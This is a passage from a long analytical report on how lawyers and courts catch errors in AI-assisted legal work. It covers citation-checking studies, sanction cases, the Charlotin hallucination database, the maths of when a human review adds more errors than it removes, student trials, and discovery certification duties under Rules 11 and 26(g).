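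Mondaq (2026) concludes that lawyers shouldn't rely on a second AI tool to check the first. Its examples include a lawyer who drafted a filing with three tools and a self-represented man who consulted four. But the article doesn't say that either of them used one tool to look up another's citations in a database, which is a much better use of AI.

Liu and colleagues tested that use by planting errors in extracts from old appeal briefs and giving models access to CourtListener and web search. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a ready-made agent running Opus 4.8, found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test material contained errors, close to the share in the Flycatcher brief. For a brief with 60 citations and 14 errors in the same mix, those rates would give roughly the following results.

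| | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the models found over 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5 also found 95% of the altered quotations, although the researchers list these among the errors that models struggle with. It found 83% of the misrepresented rulings but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly reports that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

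Missing records also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Newer models may do better, but they can't check a citation against a decision they can't access.

So Mondaq's advice is too strict if it means never using AI to check citations. Brandt's lawyers could sensibly run such a tool first and start with the cases it flags. They would still have to open the others, because at these rates the tool would probably miss a few bad citations.

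### Reviewers who left the citations to each other

In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its attorneys $10,000 over a brief in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a partner with eleven years' experience drafted part of the brief with ChatGPT. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but hadn't understood that it could invent cases, and that she knew other partners would review her work. They did review it, but the lead lawyer said he didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review.

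A review by another partner might not have helped, because each reviewer could assume that someone else had checked the citations. The firm's policy required any attorney who used AI to "meticulously review" the output, which put the duty on the person who had already trusted it. Some of the firm's lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles warning against using AI without verification.

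The lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was false. The other side then identified fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief, including made-up quotations and rulings. A lawyer who did only the first check, looking up case names, and skipped the next two would have found one problem and thought the rest of the brief was sound.

Spot checks would have been much less useful here than in *Flycatcher*. One of the 58 cases was invented, so looking up ten at random would have given only a 17% chance of finding it. A spot check can show that a draft is badly wrong, but a draft that passes may still be unsafe to file.

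The English case *Cork v Smith* (2026) shows a similar gap in supervision. A junior associate at Pinsent Masons gave the court inaccurate material from an AI tool and, when the judge queried a citation, sent an AI-generated explanation that was also wrong. Goodman reports that the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check its citations against authoritative sources, and that the lawyers running the case didn't know the associate had used it. Those lawyers could hardly have adjusted their review for AI errors, but any supervisor who opened the cited sources could have caught the mistake.

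### A repaired draft that nobody read

In a Louisiana personal injury case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

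The lawyer treated the clerk's findings only as errors to fix, but they were also evidence that the rest of the draft might contain others. If several quotations are false, every other quotation from the same source is suspect. A model may also introduce new errors when it rewrites a passage, so the earlier check no longer covers that passage. Brandt's lawyers would do better to copy the correct words from the decision themselves. If they let the model make the changes, they should compare the two versions and recheck every altered citation.

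### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court filings. It records who used the AI, what was wrong and what the court did about it. The database grew from 1,870 decisions on 11 August 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people without lawyers. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI.

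The database has the same limitation. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the 2,334 cases can't be turned into an error rate. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that judges didn't mention in a ruling. Most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains.

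Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), suspects that thousands escape notice. Both could be right. To measure the rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of court filings, including older briefs for comparison. Some of the errors they found would have nothing to do with AI, since Liu and colleagues' tool found more than ten citation typos in briefs filed before 2022.

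In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", but the latest figures suggest that it may now be easing. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

The most recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin adds older cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 cases at the end of December. Adding the 1,390 cases reported for 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total, so Charlotin seems to have added many older cases after December.

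Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, which is plausible, particularly for invented cases. But the errors may also be getting harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit as saying that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. If lawyers file fewer invented cases and more misread ones, the count could fall without any drop in bad citations.

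### Opponents as a safeguard

In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer's appeal brief cited two cases that didn't exist and included a false quotation. The lawyer denied using AI and later said the citations came from another brief, which he could not locate. The opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the errors, and the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote that this failure "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", according to Mondaq. The court admonished the lawyer who filed the brief but imposed no further penalty, and it didn't create a formal duty to check an opponent's citations.

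The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeal court examines the decision below. Nobody disputed that standard, so the other side had little reason to look up the cases. Opponents mostly check the points they want to contest, so they are a reasonably good safeguard against errors that could change the result, but a poor one against errors in the rest of the brief.

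Opposing lawyers can miss invented citations even on contested points. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador, described by the Los Angeles Times, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge signed. In a Mississippi case, a judge fined lawyers on both sides for citing cases that didn't exist. An opponent under the same time pressure, perhaps using similar tools, isn't a very independent check.

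Courts can give lawyers more reason to check their opponents' filings by awarding fees for that work. In October 2026, Judge Failla ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing attorney who had exposed the invented cases, including for time spent investigating them. But she reduced the fees by 10%, largely because the lawyer paying them had limited means. The opposing attorney also had to do the work without knowing whether the court would award anything.

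Norvale's lawyers would almost certainly read *Alder v. Crane*, because $5 million could depend on it. They would probably not check a routine paragraph on how courts interpret contracts. An invented case in that paragraph might well go unnoticed, and another lawyer could copy it into the next brief.

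## Designing a lawyer's check that catches errors

Opponents and judges miss some errors, so Brandt's lawyers have to catch as many as they can before a document leaves the office. But a check can also introduce errors, because lawyers are sometimes wrong when they overrule the software.

### When a check adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a tool makes N decisions and gets E of them wrong. A lawyer reviews them all, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share f of the correct ones. After the check,

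errors left = E(1 − c) + (N − E)f

The table takes 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, and a lawyer who corrects 60% of those errors.

| | Tool's errors left | Errors the lawyer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Lawyer overturns 2% of correct decisions | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Lawyer overturns 4% of correct decisions | 20 | 38 | 58 |

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A lawyer who corrects about 60% of the wrong decisions but also overturns 4% of the correct ones leaves the work worse than before, because the check fixes about 30 errors and introduces 38. The check breaks even when f = c × E ÷ (N − E), where f is the share of correct decisions overturned, c is the share of errors caught, E is the number of errors and N is the total number of decisions. In this example, the break-even value of f is about 3.2%.

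More accurate software makes the check harder to justify. If the tool makes only 10 errors, the break-even rate falls to 0.6%, and a lawyer who overturns 2% of the correct decisions raises the number of errors from 10 to 24. A check that helped before an upgrade could therefore add errors after it, so a firm that upgrades its software should measure its reviewers' accuracy again.

The formula counts every error equally, but errors often differ in cost. Suppose each error the lawyer fixes would have cost Brandt $10,000, and each one the lawyer adds costs $500. The lawyer who overturns 4% then prevents $300,000 of losses and causes $19,000, so the check is worth having even though it raises the number of errors.

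Telling lawyers to be more suspicious will probably raise both c and f. A good check raises c without raising f much, by giving the lawyer evidence for telling wrong answers from right ones, such as the email behind each date in a timeline. What the lawyer reads also limits c. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, a lawyer who reads only the flagged ones can correct at most 40 of the tool's 60 errors, or 67%.

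### The time a check can take

A check also has to take less time than the tool saves. Williams cites a "verification-value paradox", in which efficiency gains from AI increase the need to verify by hand, often leaving little net benefit.

Whether the paradox holds depends on how much of the checking is extra work. Fully checking the 60-citation brief described earlier would take about 11 hours, ten of them spent reading cases. But a lawyer who wrote the brief unaided would have read those cases anyway. If writing the brief unaided takes 25 hours and producing the AI draft takes one, the lawyer saves about 13 hours even after a full check.

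The paradox is much more serious for omissions, because finding them all means redoing the tool's work. A full check for omissions therefore can't meet the time condition, so the lawyer has to sample the source documents or search them for particular facts.

Williams lists other options, including declining the task, working without the tool, and checking part of the output while accepting the risk of errors in the rest. The most practical option is often to use the tool only for steps the lawyer can verify. For instance, Brandt's lawyers could ask it to find every clause that mentions liability, then work out the combined effect themselves.

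### Students reviewing cases with an AI assistant

The experiment that comes closest to measuring c and f involved debt claims in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, but court staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this check on GPT-4.1, now an old model. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and quotations from the file.

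The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review 12 real cases each, with or without the assistant. The table shows errors per 1,000 decisions, calculated from the rounded accuracy figures in the paper.

| | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 220 | 130 | 120 |
| Amount of the debt | 140 | 60 | 50 |
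| Amount requested matches the complaint | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Average of all seven requirements | 116 | 73 | 63 |

The students with AI also took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 49 for those without it, so this check met the time condition.

Most of the improvement came from the software, since adding the students reduced its errors only from 73 to 63, a difference that was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues say the students caught most of the AI's mistakes but don't give a catch rate. If they caught at least half, no more than about 37 of the AI's errors were left, so at least 26 of the 63 were new errors, which means the students overturned about 3% of the correct recommendations. At a catch rate of 50%, overturning 3.9% would have added as many errors as the students removed, so the check helped only slightly. Some of the new errors may have come from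 the ten-minute limit on each case, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students with AI were less accurate than the AI alone at checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint, but accuracy is a misleading measure here. Students with AI found 17 of the 18 real defects, while students without it found 11. The students with AI also rejected about 18 valid requests, which kept their accuracy down. If a false rejection only makes a debt collector correct some paperwork, while a missed defect makes an absent defendant pay too much, a court might reasonably prefer these students' errors to the software's.

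The students were new to this work, and other law students set the correct answers by majority vote, so experienced court lawyers might have decided differently from both groups. Nobody used the assistant for longer than an evening. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether people check less carefully once they are used to the assistant.

### Faster work, but no count of the errors caught

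Other trials have mostly measured the finished work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 and found that they worked much faster, but that the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the exercise with two newer tools, both from 2024 and now also dated. Vincent AI is a legal tool that retrieves sources before it writes, and o1-preview is an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Each of 127 students did six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint, two with each tool and two without AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

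LawNext (2025) reports more results from the working paper, whose figures may differ from the published ones. Quality rose in four tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, but not in the one contract-drafting task. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Supervisors could therefore find it harder to spot errors, since a well-organised memo shows fewer signs of them.

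According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), the students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, and the Vincent AI count was about the same as without AI. If every student finished, they completed about 254 assignments with each tool. The trial can't show how well the students checked the output, because it counted only the errors they left in. The 11 could be what remained of 12 hallucinations from o1-preview, which would make the students poor checkers, or of 100, which would make them good ones.

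Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to answer questions about three legal complaints. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw the complaint with AI highlighting, and others had both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from 22 minutes to under 16, while accuracy stayed between 85% and 88% in every group. The summary alone made no difference. Students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for this is weak.

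The data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the tool was a small Thomson Reuters summariser. The researchers also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish, and 58 out of 100 met that standard. Because the students never saw a bad summary, their accuracy doesn't show whether they would have noticed one.

### Using AI at the start and at the end

A common worry is that lawyers who use AI to learn an area of law will understand it too poorly to check anything later. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested this on about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in autumn 2025. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students did four tasks in order:

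1. In up to 75 minutes, they wrote a memo setting out the legal rule in five sources. One group used AI and the other didn't.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. In up to 60 minutes, they applied the rule to a client's problem in a second memo, again without AI but with their first memo to hand.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used AI.

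In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, the AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better. The group's comprehension was no worse, and its second memos were also better, even though it no longer had AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the authors, says that AI helped the students understand the rules, and notes that the advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. But the students had that memo in front of them, so the AI group may have been working from better notes. The experiment still suggests that early use of AI needn't make someone a worse checker, at least over an afternoon. The researchers had told the AI group to read the sources and check the output against them, which busy lawyers may not do.

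In the last task, students who used AI to revise weak memos improved them, but those who revised strong memos often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that made their arguments less precise, though he calls this speculation. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because memos that score unusually high tend to score lower the next time, and unusually low ones higher, even if their quality hasn't changed. This effect is hard to rule out because the trial had no group that revised without AI. Still, asking AI to polish a good brief an hour before the deadline risks making it worse for a small benefit.

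### The missing experiment on practising lawyers

No known study plants errors in AI output and counts how many practising lawyers find them. Williams complains more generally that existing studies measure how often legal AI fails, but not how likely anyone is to notice.

In a small study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two attorneys reviewed AI-written summaries for correctness. Highlighting the source text cut their average review time from 148 seconds to 83, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. Without a count of the errors they missed, we can't tell whether that extra trust was justified.

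Schwarcz says that a test of experienced lawyers would need about 100 of them for three hours each, which he can't afford. At an assumed $400 an hour, their time would cost $120,000. Some of the test material already exists. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 extracts from briefs to test AI checkers, and researchers could give the same extracts to lawyers.

Lawyers' accounts suggest which errors they would miss. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an expert jury assessed AI-written judgments for a Polish legal exam. The judgments had serious flaws, including statutes that didn't exist, but at first they seemed legally valid even to the jury.

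The rest of the evidence comes from other professions and may not carry over to law. The doctors in the experiment described earlier caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If lawyers caught 30% of the 50 errors in the first example, their check would reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly overturned fewer than 1.6% of the correct decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias in aviation and monitoring tasks: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. This finding fits Schwarcz's explanation for the spoiled memos.

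Lawyers may do better. Williams points out that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. Lawyers also sign their filings and can face sanctions, and automation bias seems to vary with accountability, according to the safety report. But doctors can also examine the output first and are accountable too, so the difference may not be large.

### Six checks compared

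The last column of this table covers published tests that have come to light. There may be others, particularly inside law firms.

| Check | Errors it should catch | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Wrong answers a lawyer would accept out of deference | Doing the task unaided | In other fields |
| Blind second review | One reviewer's slips and wrong rejections | A second reading | For measuring reviews, not as a routine check on AI |
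| Planted test errors | Careless checking | Writing the errors and removing them | On doctors and on AI checkers |
| Sampling what the tool didn't flag | Misses | Reading mostly irrelevant material | Widely, in eDiscovery |
| Checking the source, not the explanation | Invented or misread statements | Opening each source | On law students, as part of a larger package |
| Naming one person for each check | Errors that each reviewer leaves to another | Very little | Not directly |

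*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Reviewing all of Brandt's documents this way would defeat the purpose of the software. It also might not help much, because over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement among the Los Angeles students.

A quicker version looks more useful, though nobody seems to have tested it. Before opening the tool's report on the compressor contract, Brandt's lawyer could list the terms such a contract should contain, for example a duty to report safety defects within five days, and then look for each one in the contract. The list gives the lawyer a way to notice an omission, which the report alone does not.

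**Blind second review.** Adding a second lawyer can make the results worse, depending on who can overrule the tool. The next table assumes that each lawyer independently corrects 60% of the tool's 50 errors and overturns 2% of its 950 correct decisions.

| Who can overturn the tool | Tool's errors left | Errors lawyers add | Total | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 20 | 19 | 39 | 1,000 |
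| Either of two lawyers | 8 | 38 | 46 | 2,000 |
| Two lawyers, only if both agree | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2,000 |
| Two lawyers, with a third deciding when they differ | 18 | 1 | 19 | about 2,060 |

Letting either lawyer overrule the tool doubles the reading and leaves more errors than one lawyer working alone. Having a third lawyer settle disagreements adds only about 60 readings and cuts the number of errors to 19. Worledge and colleagues established their correct answers in a similar way, taking the majority view of three students who had each coded the case independently.

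The real gain would be smaller, because lawyers tend to have trouble with the same documents. It would almost disappear if the second lawyer saw the first one's answer and simply agreed with it. Two full readings are also too expensive for most document reviews, so Brandt would probably use this method on a sample or on the most important decisions.

**Planted test errors.** When lawyers accept most AI output unchanged, the tool may be reliable or the lawyers may be lenient, as Williams notes. A firm can find out which by planting errors in the documents they check. Suppose a colleague plants 30 errors in a set of AI-drafted documents, and Brandt's lawyers find 18 of them (60%), along with 12 genuine errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the documents contained roughly 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 genuine errors, and about eight remain.

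With only 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Lawyers who know about the test will also read more carefully than usual, and a test that plants only invented cases won't measure how well they spot real cases that have been misread. The firm should also count the correct passages that its lawyers change, because otherwise it will learn c but not f. It should run the whole test on copies so that no planted error reaches the court.

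**Sampling what the tool didn't flag** is the best tested of the six. Williams calls eDiscovery the one area of legal technology with a sufficient body of evidence, largely because it involves sorting a fixed set of documents, and lawyers can code a sample at reasonable cost. The earlier sections on disclosure and contracts explain what such samples can and can't find.

The sample has to include answers that the tool gives with high stated confidence. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on four problems, Perplexity on nine and Meta AI on 19. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all of these errors.

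Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Legal tools can be built to make checking easy. In the Los Angeles assistant, the model first picks out quotations. Ordinary software then confirms that each one appears in the file and replaces it with the exact text before the model writes its recommendation. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue more broadly that interface design is essential to governing legal AI.

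This procedure should prevent invented quotations, but it won't stop a model from quoting the wrong passage. The assistant retrieves only four or ten pages for each question, so it can also miss the relevant page. In Brandt's contract, a tool could quote the $5 million liability cap accurately and still fail to mention clause 31.4, which undoes it. The lawyer needs to read the text around the quotation and search for other clauses that refer to the quoted one.

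The Los Angeles trial is encouraging for this design, but it compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had no assistant. Measuring the effect of the quotations would require another group that received the same recommendations without them.

In the *Jordan* case, several partners reviewed a brief and none checked the citations. Brandt's firm could avoid this by making one associate responsible for confirming that every case exists and every quotation is exact, while the partner reads the cases on which the liability cap depends. Each would record which decisions they opened. The firm also has to give them enough time to do this, or the assignment will only determine who is blamed for an error without helping to catch it.

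A general policy is a weak substitute for specific instructions on checking. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. The policy didn't say how much checking the task needed.

Warnings take even less effort but are also unreliable. Scientific American mentions a lawyer whom a court sanctioned for continuing to file hallucinated material after being told to stop. A warning may also change behaviour only on the task it mentions. If a firm warns its lawyers about invented cases, they have a reason to look up case names, but no new reason to read what the real cases decided or to check a contract's cross-references. Warnings probably work better when they name a specific action, such as opening every cited decision.

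### When to leave the tool's answer alone

People also miss a great deal without AI. The Los Angeles court's lawyers spend an average of four minutes checking each default judgment against more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. Six cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but they show that the human alternative to an imperfect AI check may also be imperfect. The opioid review is further evidence of this, since giving reviewers a veto made the production much less complete.

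A lawyer may leave fewer errors by checking only the types of document the tool often gets wrong. Suppose the tool makes one decision on each of 1,000 documents and gets 50 wrong, and 30 of those errors are in 100 difficult documents, such as scanned forms and spreadsheets. A lawyer who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct decisions would leave 39 errors after checking everything, but about 33 after checking only the difficult 100, a tenth of the documents. Checking the other 900 would fix 12 errors and add about 18.

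To do this, Brandt's lawyers would need to know which decisions are difficult. They could learn that from earlier samples, or by running two different tools and reading the documents where their results differ. They would also have to keep sampling the 900, because a change in the documents or the software could make an easy group difficult without anyone noticing.

The calculation again gives every error the same weight, although the March email could be among the 900 documents that nobody reads. Brandt's lawyers could therefore accept the software's decisions on routine invoices and use some of the time saved to read the engineers' emails from the months before the sale.

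## Who answers for an error

Suppose Brandt's lawyers use prompted review, and the software marks the engineer's March email not relevant. Nobody reads it, so Norvale never receives it. An associate had written the review instructions, which described "cooling failures in the trailers sold to Norvale", so they didn't cover trouble from the summer before. A senior associate signed Brandt's response, and a partner ran the case. Eight months later, the engineer mentions the email in a deposition, and Norvale's lawyers ask why they have never seen it.

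Brandt must hand it over promptly, because Rule 26(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to correct a response once it learns the response is materially incomplete. Whether anyone deserves a penalty depends first on what the senior associate's signature meant.

### What the signature certifies

Courts have imposed many of the fines for invented cases under Rule 11, which covers briefs and other papers presented to the court. A lawyer who signs one certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. Rule 11(d) expressly excludes discovery.

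Discovery has its own certification, in part (g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*. A lawyer who signs a disclosure, the basic information that each side must volunteer, certifies that it is "complete and correct" to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who signs a response to the other side's request certifies that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and isn't unreasonable or unduly burdensome, but the text on responses doesn't mention completeness.

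McConnell (2019), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, concludes that nobody has to certify that a response to a document request is complete. Some judges read Rule 26(g) more strictly. In *Grullon v. Lewis*, the court applied the words "complete and correct" to a discovery response and found a violation, according to EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight*. The plaintiff had complained that defence counsel let their clients judge what was relevant.

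McConnell has the better reading of the text, but that reading doesn't excuse a poor search. The committee that drafted the rule explained in 1983 that the signature certifies a reasonable effort to ensure the client has provided all the responsive documents available to it. So Brandt's senior associate certified a reasonable effort, and missing one email doesn't by itself make that certification false.

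If the effort was inadequate, Rule 26(g) is in one way harsher than Rule 11. Rule 11 lets a judge decide whether to punish a violation, but Rule 26(g) requires a sanction for an improper discovery certification unless the signer had substantial justification. That sanction can fall on the signer, the client or both. Rule 26(g) doesn't mention the law firm, whereas Rule 11 normally makes the firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

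### A reasonable inquiry when nobody read the documents

Long before language models, lawyers signed for document productions they had not read. The 1983 committee left it to the judge to decide what is reasonable in light of all the circumstances, and Litigation & Trial (2014) adds that lawyers can't escape sanctions merely by showing they meant well. No rule sets a minimum number of documents to read or a minimum recall.

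The closest older cases involve lawyers who delegated the search to their client. In *Venator v. Interstate Resources*, defence counsel gave the plaintiff's requests to the client's human resources manager, who searched alone and missed responsive material. According to K&L Gates' *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc* (2016), the court found two violations of Rule 26(g). The court said that a non-lawyer typically needs more guidance than a copy of the requests, and that lawyers have duties both before and after the search.

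*Venator* did not involve AI, but it compares fairly directly with prompted review. If Brandt's associate pasted Norvale's requests into the tool, ran it once and glanced at some flagged emails, the firm did about as much as the lawyers in *Venator*. Suppose instead that the team explained the dispute in the instructions, tested them, had an independent lawyer code a sample from the whole collection and reran the review after finding errors. The review could still have missed the March email, but the senior associate would have a good defence.

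ComplexDiscovery makes a similar argument about *Schulte*. When people don't read most of the documents, it argues, a reasonable inquiry consists of the design of the prompts, the sampling and the validation records. Brandt's lawyers would need to keep roughly these records:

| Record | What it would show about the March email |
|---|---|
| Search terms and date limits, with the number of documents removed | Whether the email ever reached the model |
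| Every version of the instructions, with its author and date | When the review narrowed to Norvale's own trailers, and who narrowed it |
| Model version, settings and cutoff score | Whether the lawyers tested the same system that rejected the email |
| Samples, with each coder's decisions | How many misses the lawyers had reason to expect when they signed |
| Corrections and reruns | Whether they acted on similar emails that turned up in a sample |
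| Name of the person who approved the result | Who decided that the review was good enough |

The version matters because vendors update models, sometimes in the middle of a case. A sample taken in May is weak evidence of how a different model performs in July. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore includes periodic reassessment of a system in the duty of competence.

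Keeping these records carries a risk for Brandt. It may be able to withhold its lawyers' instructions as work product, but if it relies on them to prove that the inquiry was reasonable, a judge will probably let Norvale see them. The lawyers should therefore write the instructions assuming that an opponent may read them.

### The associate, the partner and the firm

A separate set of duties comes from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. Courts enforce the discovery rules within the lawsuit, while state disciplinary authorities enforce the conduct rules by acting against the lawyer's licence. Almost all the relevant duties set a standard of reasonableness. Rule 1.1 requires the skill and thoroughness reasonably necessary for the task, and Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential.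 Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers, staff and outside vendors working for them meet professional standards.

The associate who wrote the narrow instructions is responsible for doing so competently. But under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question doesn't break the conduct rules. If the partner decided that "cooling failures" meant failures in Norvale's trailers, and the request could fairly bear that meaning, the rule probably protects the associate. The partner doesn't automatically answer for the associate's mistake. Rule 5.1 makes a supervisor responsible for another lawyer's violation if the supervisor ordered it, approved it, or knew of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. The partner could also be held responsible for poor supervision, for instance for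 giving a second-year associate sole charge of the instructions and never asking for test results. If the partner learns of the email before the deposition and keeps quiet, that is concealment of evidence, even if the original mistake was honest.

The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand the tool's limits, get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a system that learns from its inputs, and check the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Firms must adopt clear policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory and does not quantify how much checking is required.

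The ABA does give one useful example: a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The principle is sensible, but such a test can easily miss rare errors. In the earlier acquisition example, the tool missed five uncapped indemnities among 1,000 contracts. A lawyer who checked it on 20 random contracts would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of the five. The lawyer could therefore follow the ABA's example in good faith and learn almost nothing about the tool's most expensive errors.

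In *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum*, Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares (2025) called it an open question how much review the duty of competence requires. A California proposal has since shown how hard it is to answer that question in a rule. In March 2026, a State Bar committee proposed that lawyers "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client. The draft had no exception for routine or low-stakes work (LawSites, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). If each label in a document review counts as an output, the rule would have required the lawyers in *Schulte* to verify 204,444 labels, and AI review would save nothing.

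The committee backed away from this in June. The revised draft, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of using the technology, including its inputs and outputs. They would still have to verify every authority they cite to a court, a client or anyone else. Comments closed in August, and the California Supreme Court has the final say. The revision is less demanding as written but probably better for document review, because it also covers the instructions given to the tool, which is where Brandt's associate went wrong.

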